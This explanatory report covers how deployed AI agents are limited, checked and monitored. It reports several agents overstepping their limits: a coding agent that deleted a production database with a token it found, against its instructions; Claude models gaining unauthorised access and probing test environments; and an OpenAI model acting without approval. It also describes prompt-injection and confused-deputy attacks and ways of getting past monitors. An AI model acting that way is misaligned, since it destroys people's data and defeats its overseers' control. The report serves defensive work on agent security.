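# Monitoring and controlling AI agents in use, and how risk changes as more of them run

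## AI agents in use: who builds them, who runs them and how many there are

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools and left to take a series of actions towards a goal. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, while an agent given the same question may open files, run programs, search a database, send messages or spend money, choosing each step based on the last. Programmers adopted agents first, and by the middle of 2026 office workers and private individuals were using them too. An agent's mistakes can affect real files and bank accounts, so the companies that make and run agents need ways to limit, check and stop them.

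### One task, from request to result

Suppose an online shop gives a coding agent access to its code and customer database. An employee tells the agent that some customers have paid sales tax twice and asks it to find the cause and fix the problem. The software around the model, called the harness, sends the model this request along with the shop's standing instructions and a list of tools. The model writes a short plan and then a tool call, which is a request for a single action outside the model, such as running a command or sending an email. In this case, the model requests a search of the code for every line that mentions tax. Because the model can only produce text, the harness runs the search and returns the result as text, which the model uses to choose the next step.

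Twenty rounds later, the agent has found a function that runs twice on some orders, removed the duplicate and run the shop's tests, which pass. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes the same cycle in *Trustworthy agents in practice*, in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating until it finishes or needs a person.

But the employee also asked the agent to put things right, and the database holds 400 orders with the wrong tax. The agent could refund them all with one command, or it could stop and ask. The shop can undo the code change in seconds because it keeps old versions of its files, but it can't easily reverse 400 refunds or recall the emails sent with them. What the agent does depends on how the developer trained the model to treat ambiguous requests, whether the harness requires confirmation before a payment, whether the shop connected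 a refund tool, and whether the agent can reach the live database or only a copy. Anthropic calls these four layers the model, the harness, the tools and the environment, and warns that attackers can exploit even a well-trained model through a badly configured harness or an overly permissive tool.

During a run, the harness can save the agent's instructions, written reasoning, tool calls and results in a record called the transcript. Someone investigating later why 400 customers got a refund would start with this record.

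### Who controls what, and who can see it

The developer is the company that trains the model. The operator is the company or person that puts the agent to work and gives it access to systems, in this case the shop. The user is the employee who typed the request. One party can hold several roles. Somebody who installs an agent on a home computer is both operator and user, and a developer that sells a finished coding agent also writes the harness, which is part of the operator's job.

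*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, published by OpenAI in 2023 (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues), is an early statement of how responsibility for an agent is divided. It makes the developer responsible for the model's general abilities and behaviour. The "system deployer", roughly the operator here, writes the instructions, connects the tools and builds the interface, and the user sets the particular goal. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and finds, too late for a refund, that it has bought a plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, the user could have chosen not to let the agent make purchases, and the airline could have required a human's consent.

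Each party could have prevented the loss, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues therefore wanted at least one person or company to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, with agreed baseline practices to show who had fallen short. They did not settle exactly how to divide responsibility, and the division probably has to vary. They suggested that a doctor using a diagnostic agent in a hospital might carry more of the responsibility than a consumer using a diagnostic app at home.

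*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic can see little of what agents do when other firms build them on its models. It receives separate requests and cannot reliably group them into one agent's session. It also cannot tell whether a financial trade ordered by Claude is real or simulated, or whether a person later reviews Claude's output. By contrast, it can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent.

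The operator can keep full transcripts and check them against its own systems, but it does not see how the same model behaves for other customers. The user sees only what the operator's interface shows, which is why Shavit and colleagues wanted deployers to give users a ledger of the agent's actions. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a bank that uses agents to sign up clients. Even if the bank is willing to pay to log everything, several parties hold the records and do not share them.

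### Limits, checks and intervention

Shavit and colleagues listed seven practices. One is testing whether an agent suits its task. The other six fall into three kinds of control, based on when they take effect.

Limits apply before an agent acts. The operator blocks some tools, requires a person's approval for others, or relies on cautious defaults that the developer trained into the model. Checks happen while the agent works or afterwards. People read the transcript, or a monitor (a program, often another AI model) scans the agent's activity and flags or blocks what looks wrong. An identifier that ties an agent to a responsible person is also a check. Intervention comes once something is wrong, and means halting the agent, withdrawing its credentials and dealing with half-finished work. For the shop, a read-only database password is a limit, a monitor that detects a burst of refunds is a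 check, and cancelling the agent's access at the 30th refund is an intervention.

Testing an agent before release is not enough, however thorough the tests. One reason is that small error rates compound over long tasks, as Shavit and colleagues pointed out. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and errors are independent and go uncorrected, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, an agent completes a 50-step task correctly about 61% of the time. Real agents often correct their own errors, so this forecast is too pessimistic, but it shows why good scores on single steps are weak evidence that an agent will complete a long task. One company that built an agent for troubleshooting cloud servers tested information gathering, calculation and reasoning separately. This is sensible, but it doesn't show whether the agent can reliably combine the three.

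Testing can miss rare failures that appear when an agent runs many more tasks. If 10,000 trial tasks produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an operator running a million tasks could see about 300 failures. This estimate assumes that the trials resemble real use, but real use includes odd requests and encounters with other agents that testers did not anticipate.

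People also change how they use an agent after its release. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for beginners, so they were still supervising the agent, but more by interrupting it than by approving its actions in advance. A laboratory test of the model cannot measure this change or predict which passwords an operator will later give the agent. Srikumar and Nguyen similarly point out that constraints work against failures somebody predicted, while monitoring is meant for the rest.

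### How many agents are at work

Nobody publishes a count of running agents. The closest available figures count the people who use them, and the largest come from OpenAI. *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that in late September 2026 the company announced more than 35 million weekly users of ChatGPT Work and Codex, its agent for coding and office tasks, and 2.5 million businesses using its products of any kind. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts its total weekly users at 1.2 billion, so the agent products have about 3% as many users. At the start of June, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) gave just over 5 million weekly users for Codex alone. Use clearly grew fast over those four months, but the figures don't establish a sevenfold rise because the later one includes a second product.

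*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and paid academic contractors, gives the most detailed picture of these users. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026, but fewer than 1% of people with active personal accounts had used Codex in the previous 28 days, against 17.3% of those with business accounts and nearly everyone inside OpenAI. The few people who use Codex use it heavily, and it produced 16.5% of all the text that Codex and ChatGPT generated for personal accounts and 63.3% for business accounts. The distinction between chatbot and agent is also not clear-cut, since 21.9% of exchanges in ordinary ChatGPT involved at least one outside tool.

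Programmers are still the largest group of Codex users, but the number of other users is growing faster. OpenAI reported that office workers made up about 20% of users at the start of June 2026, and that their number was growing more than three times as fast as that of developers. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that between August 2025 and early June 2026 the number of non-developers using Codex grew 137-fold among personal users and 189-fold in organisations, though multiples this large mostly reflect a tiny starting number. The tasks are also getting bigger. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that 25.6% of sampled personal users had handed over at least one task that would take an experienced human more than eight hours. A model estimated the task times, using a 0.1% sample of users who allow OpenAI to train on their queries.

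The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Among respondents from organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling up agents in some part of the business, compared with 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%. But no single business function, not even IT, had more than 12% of respondents scaling up agents in it.

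McKinsey's respondents also work for organisations that are unusually likely to use AI. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation used it regularly. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which draws on a nationally representative survey, puts the share of American businesses using any AI at only 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026. The share running agents must be lower still. McKinsey's numbers are best read as a guide to large firms.

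### What agents may do

What agents are allowed to do matters as much as how many there are. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its API and had Claude classify them. Almost half concerned software engineering. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% seemed to have some human involvement. The 73% is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of the calls looked irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 calls.

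Srikumar and Nguyen write that the share of "action" tools, those that edit files, run code or move money, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. Readers would naturally take this widely repeated figure to mean that two-thirds of agents' tools now act on the world, or perhaps that two-thirds of what agents do affects the world.

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 publicly available tools built on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting tools to AI models. Stein used Claude to sort them into tools that read data, tools that analyse it and action tools, which change something. Action tools made up 36% of the tools published but 65% of monthly downloads from two public software libraries. Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 tool packages to download records. Each download, which records an installation, was counted as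 one use of every tool in the package, so packages with more tools had more weight. Stein did not observe whether agents ever called the tools.

Stein cautions that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. The starting figure is also uncertain. The protocol first appeared in November 2024, so the 27% describes its first month, and a chart caption in *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary from the UK government's AI Security Institute, where Stein works, gives 24% instead.

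The shift toward action tools is still believable. Among packages from registered companies, action tools rose from 21% to 71% of downloads, and most of the overall shift came from tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a computer. Such tools are hard to limit because the same browser tool can read a train timetable or empty a bank account. Total monthly downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, so installations of action tools grew greatly, whatever their exact share.

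### From use to harm

An incident is an event in which an agent's action causes harm or exceeds the agent's authority. Exposure is the amount of agent activity in which an incident could occur, counted in tasks, hours or tool calls, and the incident rate is incidents divided by exposure. If exposure grows tenfold while the rate halves, there are five times as many incidents. The choice of unit matters because, as tasks grow longer, the rate per task can rise while the rate per tool call stays flat.

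User numbers and downloads are poor measures of exposure. Johnston and colleagues found that more than 10% of Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. In September, OpenAI introduced agents that take on ongoing responsibilities, which can add hours of activity without adding users.

With use growing this fast, it is unclear whether limits, checks and means of intervention are keeping up as more agents are built, or how harm changes with use. If agents failed independently and at a constant rate, harm would grow in proportion to use, and if people learned from each incident, it would grow more slowly. Shavit and colleagues described a case that fits neither pattern. A lender's chatbots fail on 1% of loan applications, which a few employees handle by hand. Then one fault takes down every chatbot at once, and lending stops.

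## Limiting what an agent can do before it acts

Limits work even when nobody is watching the agent. An operator can give the agent its own identity, restrict what that identity may do, make its credentials expire, confine it to an isolated computer, block its outbound traffic, test each tool call against rules, or make it wait for a person's approval. In April 2026, a small company with few of these limits lost its database to a coding agent. The company and its hosting provider both published accounts that can be used to examine what each limit would have changed.

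### The April 2026 database deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and customer records. The deletion happened on 24 April, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* listing. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described it about a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The company was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. During a routine job in the staging environment, a version of the system kept for testing, the agent ran into a credential that didn't match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting provider. The deletion required an API token, which works as a password for software, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created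 the token for adding and removing web domains and did not know it could also be used to delete live data.

The agent sent Railway a single request, and Railway's system carried it out without requiring confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live production database and the backups stored with it. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars that the rental firms had no record of, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Soon afterwards, Abdelwahab reported in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, that the company had recovered all the data.

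The agent's written instructions prohibited destructive commands. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. This is weak evidence of why it acted, since a model can produce a plausible reason after the fact. The main rule it quoted, read strictly, also covers only git, a version-control program, and not storage volumes. Crane concluded that the token system and the API must enforce such rules, because a model may not obey the instructions it reads. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, similarly advises operators to treat the model as an untrusted source of code and check what it produces before running it.

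### Identity, permissions and credentials

An agent that logs in with an employee's account can do whatever the employee can, and the logs will show the employee's name. The alternative is to give each agent its own identity. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic keys, keeping a register of agents, and refusing access to any agent or key not on the register. Government agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK issued the guidance jointly (CISA, 2026).

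When each agent has its own identity, a stolen key exposes only one agent, and an operator can cut that agent off without disturbing the rest. Separate identities don't help when an identity has too many permissions. The agencies describe a company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses and sends the agent carefully worded requests. The agent then changes contracts and approves payments that the attacker had no direct access to. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, and it is hard to spot because the agent's actions look like a trusted agent's normal work in the logs.

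A separate identity would not have protected PocketOS, because the agent used a token it was never meant to have. A stricter version, which ties an agent's credentials to the environment it runs in, might have. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which came out of a May 2026 meeting of researchers, developers and officials, describes how Google Cloud does this so that a stolen credential is useless anywhere else. If Railway had tied the domain token to the program that managed domains, the agent could have read the token but not used it.

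Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs. Casper and Mindermann found similar wording in official documents from Singapore and China and count the principle among the clearest areas of agreement. They want an agent's permissions to change with its current task, whereas operators have traditionally set permissions once.

Least privilege can rule out whole categories of action. A shop's agent without permission to issue refunds can't issue them, whatever it reads or infers. But permissions usually allow more than a task requires. The agencies give the example of an agent that installs security patches and so needs write access to company computers. An insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because the access it needs for the patch also lets it delete the logs.

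This limit would most clearly have protected PocketOS, but the two accounts disagree about whether it was available. Crane writes that every Railway token is effectively all-powerful. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, down to a single environment within a project, but concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Crane needed a token that could only change domains. Abdelwahab describes the narrower tokens as limiting where a token works, and mentions detailed permissions only for OAuth, a login system for outside apps. If the domains belonged to the live service, a token restricted to that environment could perhaps still have deleted the live database.

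Short-lived credentials reduce the risk from old credentials that have been left in place and forgotten. The agencies recommend credentials that expire when a job is complete and, for high-impact actions, credentials issued only when needed. They also recommend that systems check permission at every request, since an attacker can exploit an approval granted when the agent started. The PocketOS token was long-lived and stored on a disk. With an expiry date, it would probably have stopped working before the agent found it. Expiry doesn't prevent misuse of a credential that is still live, though, and no practical lifetime is short enough to reliably stop an action that takes nine seconds.

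### Isolation and outbound traffic

An isolated environment, or sandbox, is a container or virtual machine in which the agent can reach only the files the operator makes available. Casper and Mindermann cite Anthropic's argument that an agent needs barriers around both its files and its network access. An attacker who takes over an agent with only the file barrier can make it send out anything it can read. If the agent has only the network barrier, it can alter system files and escape the sandbox. OpenAI has run its Codex agent with network access off by default and file edits restricted to the active workspace. Huawei Cloud warned people installing OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, that without isolation it runs directly on their machine with their permissions, so anyone who takes over the agent also takes over the machine.

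Isolation doesn't prevent harm inside the sandbox or through the openings an operator leaves in it. The software around an agent can also have security flaws. Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 such flaws in 11 frameworks, and each flaw let an attacker run code remotely. Besides isolating agents, some developers use classifiers to watch for escape attempts.

In the PocketOS case, a sandbox containing only the project folder would have hidden the token if it was stored outside that folder. Otherwise, the agent would still have found it. Abdelwahab says the token was on the user's machine, and Crane says it was in a file unrelated to the task.

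Blocking outbound traffic except to approved addresses stops an agent from sending data to strangers or fetching malicious programs. An agent with no route to Railway could not have deleted anything there. But an agent working on a test system hosted by Railway may well need that route. Railway's API takes domain changes and volume deletions at the same address, so a filter that checks only addresses can't allow one and block the other.

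### Checking each tool call: how RATION works

A program has to read the request itself to distinguish a domain change from a deletion. The simplest rule check compares the tool's name and arguments with a list. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, October 2026) also keeps running totals, because a series of calls can do harm even if each one is permitted. In the paper's example, an agent allowed to restart a service reads a planted log entry telling it to do so. One restart is harmless, but constant restarts keep the service offline. The planted entry is an indirect prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that the agent reads while working. The researchers, from the AI company Perplexity and two universities, designed RATION mainly to counter this kind of attack.

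RATION builds a separate policy for each task, partly from the user's request and partly from history. Before the agent starts, a language model called the Provisioner extracts explicit constraints from the request. These can fix a value (send the email only to this address), cap a single action (at most $200 per transfer) or cap a total (at most three emails). The Provisioner works from the request and the descriptions of the available tools, so an instruction hidden in a web page can't change the policy.

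For the historical part, RATION sorts past requests into categories, such as making payments or managing files, and uses records of how the agent carried them out when nobody was attacking it. Each category allows every tool used in its past runs. It also has thresholds for the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact outsiders, and the amount of text the model processes. Each threshold is set at the 95th percentile of those runs, or at the maximum if there are fewer than 20. A request that fits no category gets every tool and the highest thresholds of any category.

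While the agent works, the Risk Monitor, a program that uses no AI, intercepts each tool call. It checks the tool and its arguments, calculates what the running totals would be if the call ran, and updates its count of calls only after the call has run. If a call breaks an explicit constraint or uses a tool that is not on the list, the monitor blocks it and sends the agent the rule that was broken. If a call would cross one of the three historical thresholds, the monitor holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider.

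The thresholds get this milder treatment because legitimate work will sometimes cross them. Up to one past run in 20 exceeded each threshold, so with three thresholds as many as 15% of ordinary tasks could trigger at least one. After each intervention the monitor multiplies the threshold by 1.5, so that an agent with a long but legitimate task isn't interrupted again at its very next call. If the threshold starts at 10 calls, the agent has to reconsider when it tries to go past 10, 15, 22 and then 33 calls, and it would be interrupted six times before reaching 100. The historical thresholds can therefore slow a persistent agent but never stop it, whereas a total taken from the user's request stays fixed.

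In the example of the online shop with 400 wrongly taxed orders, if the employee tells the agent to refund at most $20 per order, RATION can enforce that limit exactly. If the employee only asks the agent to put things right, the request contains no number to extract. The allowed list would still block the refund tool if no earlier bug-fixing task had used it. But if the tool is on the list, one command that refunds all 400 orders counts as a single call.

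The PocketOS deletion would probably have got through for the same reason. It was a single call, unlikely to push any running total over its limit, and it used the command line, which appears in almost any coding agent's history. An explicit instruction to stay within staging might have helped, but only if the monitor could identify a production volume from its ID.

### What the RATION experiments measured

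Du and colleagues compared RATION with 13 other defences on four sets of simulated tasks. They used GPT-5.4 for one set and GPT-4.1 for the rest because attacks still sometimes worked on those models. On DTap, the hardest set, which covers 14 kinds of work, attacks succeeded 38.7% of the time with no defence and 16.5% with RATION. On the other three sets, attacks succeeded between 46.8% and 62.5% of the time with no defence and at most 1.4% with RATION. When there was no attack, the share of tasks the agent completed with and without RATION differed by at most five percentage points on any set.

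The researchers also added the rules one kind at a time. On AgentDyn, a set of open-ended tasks, constraining single calls based on the user's request cut attack success from 53.7% to 22.4%. Adding the user's limits on running totals lowered it to 9.1%, then the allowed list lowered it to 5.9% and the historical thresholds to 1.4%. The historical thresholds also reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, from 70% to 63.3%, and they did not reduce attack success in DTap's telecoms tasks. Limits on running totals therefore help, but mostly when the user sets them, and the thresholds learned from history are the least proven part of the system.

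In one experiment, as in the PocketOS case, an ordinary obstacle led an agent to improvise, with no attacker involved. The user asked for a web page that didn't exist, and in 83.3% of runs the undefended agent did something unsafe, such as probing addresses it hadn't been asked to visit. The best rival defence reduced this to 25%, and RATION reduced it to zero. The sample looks small, since every percentage reported for this test is a multiple of one-twelfth.

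Attackers who know the defence do better against it. When the researchers ran two automated searches for attacks tailored to RATION on the telecoms tasks, the attack success rate rose from 6.4% to 12.0% with one method and 15.7% with the other. Most of the successful attacks tampered with tool descriptions, which RATION assumes are accurate, and restoring the original descriptions cut the success rate to 1.2%. This is a lot to assume when operators install tools from public libraries, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners specifically warn about misleading tool descriptions. The experiments also used cleaner histories than an operator would have. These came from attack-free runs of similar tasks in the same test set, whereas real logs contain mistakes, and any tool that an agent once misused would end up on the allowed list.

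### Asking a person first

Human approval can stop errors that no rule covers if the person reads and understands the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence that they approve without reading, since most requests are for harmless commands. Hyrax, a software vendor, notes that the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, and infers that they read plans carefully but not permission requests. They may also reject more plans because they find more to object to in them.

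Anthropic's controlled test is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, each of 1,053 paid testers received a dangerous command that looked like a routine request. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, blocked it. The share who blocked it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, which fits approval fatigue. Fatigue can't fully explain the result, because roughly five in six testers failed to block the command even early in a session. Paid testers may also be less careful than people guarding their own systems.

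Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier that decides whether an action may go ahead in its "auto mode". The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%) and did no worse in long sessions. If the testers' misses were independent of the classifier's, using both would have let through 9.5% of the commands, compared with 11% for the classifier alone. Auto mode is now the default on most of Anthropic's subscription plans, but Enterprise customers have to switch it on.

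The classifier's results vary greatly from test to test. Anthropic's own figures, cited in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, show that it missed 17% of real cases where an agent had overstepped and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an independent test, using 128 deliberately ambiguous server-management scenarios, in which the classifier missed 81%. Many of the risky changes in that test were file edits that bypassed the classifier.

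Ambiguity probably accounts for much of the difference. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow risky actions when the user's intent is unclear or when the model lacks context about the surrounding systems, and it still recommends isolated environments. The PocketOS agent similarly lacked knowledge of which system it was changing. A human reviewer might have struggled too, because although the command contained the word "volumeDelete", it identified the volume only by a code and did not mention production.

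Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as typing the volume's name or answering a text message. People would see what they are about to lose, and an agent could not avoid the confirmation by using a different tool, because the hosting company would enforce it.

Operators can also require approval for fewer actions. Casper and Mindermann cite Singapore's official framework, which reserves approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and cases the user has specified. About 8 in every 1,000 tool calls in Anthropic's sample looked irreversible, so requiring approval only for those would rarely interrupt anyone. Fewer requests would also make it harder for attackers to wear reviewers down on purpose, a tactic Google DeepMind researchers expect. But it is hard to identify which calls need approval. The Australian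 Signals Directorate and its partners want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide this. An agent can misjudge its own actions; the PocketOS agent, by its own account, mistook the deletion for a change to a test system.

### Official advice to operators

The agencies' advice is stricter than much current practice. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to consider first whether simpler automation would do or whether the task is worth doing. Operators should give agents little access at first and widen it gradually, prevent them from writing to logs, and require a person to approve any request to delete logs. Until standards mature, the agencies want operators to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice to begin with lower-risk uses and expand from there.

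This guidance is not law, and an operator could easily follow its advice about low-risk tasks and still lose a database. The PocketOS agent was doing routine work on a test system, which most operators would have called low-risk. The danger came from what the agent could access, so a risk assessment has to cover an agent's access as well as its task.

In their companion report on agents, Casper and Mindermann divide responsibility for limiting an agent's access among several parties. The company that builds the agent should restrict its permissions to the current task and detect attempts to gain more. The operator should adapt those restrictions to its own systems, decide which actions need fresh authorisation, and keep the agent from having excessive access to the machine it runs on. Cloud platforms should supply isolated environments with restricted files and network access. Casper and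 Mindermann acknowledge that these controls address agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning, but not an agent that works exactly as its engineers built it and pursues the wrong goal effectively.

### What tight limits cost

Every limit risks blocking something the task needs. Du and colleagues measured this effect by counting the tasks agents completed under each defence when there was no attack. The table shows some of their results. Tool Filter restricts which tools the agent may use, CaMeL separates the agent's planning from its handling of untrusted data, and DRIFT checks tool calls against a plan it can revise during the task.

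| Defence | DTap: attacks that succeeded | DTap: tasks completed without attack | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 80.7% | 53.7% | 68.3% |
| Tool Filter | 11.2% | 29.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL | 28.4% | 68.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| DRIFT | 29.2% | 67.5% | 5.4% | 36.7% |
| RATION | 16.5% | 80.4% | 1.4% | 63.3% |

On AgentDyn, Tool Filter stopped every attack, but the agent completed none of its tasks. These tasks require an agent to change its plan as it learns more, which is hard with a list of tools fixed in advance. RATION preserved most of the agent's useful work, although the AgentDyn completion figures have a margin of error of about 12 points. RATION also made the models process a third more text on the telecoms tasks, which an operator would have to pay for.

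Limits take staff time as well. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Manual approval makes the agent wait. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), but these customers chose to adopt it and may already have been working faster.

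People tend to get around limits they find tiresome, so a limit's inconvenience is itself a risk. Claude Code has a setting that turns off all permission requests, and Anthropic considers it unsafe in most situations. Huawei Cloud cautioned OpenClaw users against granting permissions with a single click to save time. Abdelwahab writes that the easiest way to create a token at Railway gave it more access than the work required.

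Some limits barely reduce the useful work an agent can do, though. A token that could only change domains would not have prevented any useful work at PocketOS, because Crane wanted the token only for changing domains. The large losses in the experiments came from predicting which tools an open-ended task would need, so operators have good reason to start with narrow credentials and to be more cautious about restricting tools.

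## Recording and checking what agents do

Operators who don't restrict an agent's tools, because doing so would prevent too much useful work, need to see what the agent does with them. They start by keeping a log. But agents write far more than people can read, so operators and developers have AI models do most of the reading. Harmful actions are hard to detect even with accurate models, mainly because they are a tiny fraction of the total.

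### From log entry to human reviewer

Suppose the online shop with 400 wrongly taxed orders has connected a refund tool, and its agent requests all 400 refunds in one call. The harness logs the time, the agent's identity, the tool's name, the orders and amounts, and the payment company's reply. It also stores the employee's request and the reasoning the agent wrote before the call. A reviewer couldn't tell who received money or why if the log showed only that the refund tool had run successfully. Srikumar and Nguyen want the industry to agree on a common log format that covers at least which model ran, which tools it used and what data it accessed. They also want it to include privacy rules from the start, such as who may read the records and how long the operator keeps them.

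A filter checks the entry first. It checks every entry, so it has to be fast and use little computing power. It may be a small AI model or a fixed rule, such as flagging more than 50 refunds in an hour. The filter flags the 400 refunds for a closer look, whether or not they are wrong.

Next, a stronger model reads the surrounding transcript. It finds that the employee asked the agent to put things right, that nobody mentioned refunds, and that the amounts match the duplicated tax. It rates the call as well-meant but possibly unauthorised and sends a short summary to a person. That person opens the transcript, asks the employee what they intended, and decides whether to let the refunds stand. Each stage handles fewer items than the one before and costs more per item.

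Developers monitor the agents their own staff use in much the same way. OpenAI described its system for internal coding agents in March 2026. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the GPT-5.4 Thinking model reviewed sessions after they ended, checked the tool calls and the agent's reasoning for behaviour that conflicted with the user's intent or the company's rules, and sent suspicious cases to people.

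By October the system had four automated layers, labeled 0 to 3 in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small programs that look for warning patterns in the numbers a model computes as it works. Layer 1 is a model that reviews the activity, layer 2 is an agent that investigates it, and layer 3 is a further automated investigation, followed by human responders. The shop could build something like the later layers from its own transcripts, but it can't use activation probes if it rents its model from a developer, because only the company running the model can see those numbers.

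### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so Crane would have learned nothing new from a review after the session. To prevent a loss like that, a monitor has to check the tool call before the harness runs it.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes a monitor of this kind, which the company built after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The monitor is a classifier that looks for a model aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape from it, or unexpectedly getting internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic had previously monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

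Ending the task is reasonable in a test, where an interrupted run does little harm, but at the shop it could leave only half the refunds paid. A blocking monitor also has to decide quickly, based only on what the agent has done so far. A monitor that runs after the session can take longer, use a more expensive model and consider how the task ended, but by then it can only limit the damage or help prevent a repeat.

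The Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* proposes three considerations for deciding which actions need a blocking check: how serious a failure would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and how much freedom the agent's design gives it, for example to choose its own tools or keep a memory between sessions. The paper classes payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible, and work in a test environment as reversible. By this standard, the shop should check refunds and customer emails before they go out, and can leave most code changes for later review.

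Harm can also build up over several calls, as with the repeated restarts that RATION is meant to stop. The shop's agent might leak the affected customers' details by saving them to a file and then emailing the file to a supplier. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the whole sequence as it develops. OpenAI built it after pausing internal use of a model that could work on its own for very long periods and had taken actions nobody approved. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

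OpenAI tested its new safeguards by rerunning a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all those they missed as low severity. This evidence is encouraging but limited. OpenAI designed the safeguards in response to failures like these, so they may do worse on unfamiliar ones, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier misbehaviour when OpenAI reran a task.

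Letting the user resume a paused session risks the same approval fatigue as permission requests. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt less often.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's agents make a million tool calls a day, and ten of those calls are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of harmful calls and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It would flag nine harmful calls and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alert in a thousand would be real.

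If a person needs five minutes to check each alert, checking a day's alerts takes more than 800 hours, so the company needs over 100 full-time reviewers. A second monitor of the same quality could first check the calls that the first one flagged. It would flag about eight of the nine harmful calls and about 100 of the 10,000 false alarms. The table shows the effect of adding monitors, assuming their errors are independent.

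| Monitors in sequence | Harmful calls flagged, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real | Hours of human checking a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% | 834 |
| Two | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% | 9 |
| Three | 7.3 | 1 | 88% | 0.7 |

Two monitors reduce the work to about what one person can do in a day, but they miss about twice as many harmful calls as one monitor. If the company cares more about catching harmful calls, it can run both monitors on every call and send a call to a person when either one flags it. It would catch 9.9 of the ten harmful calls on average, but get about 19,900 false alarms.

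A better monitor helps, but when harmful actions are rare, most of its alarms can still be false. Anthropic reported that its auto-mode classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. At that rate, a million ordinary calls would produce 4,000 false alarms.

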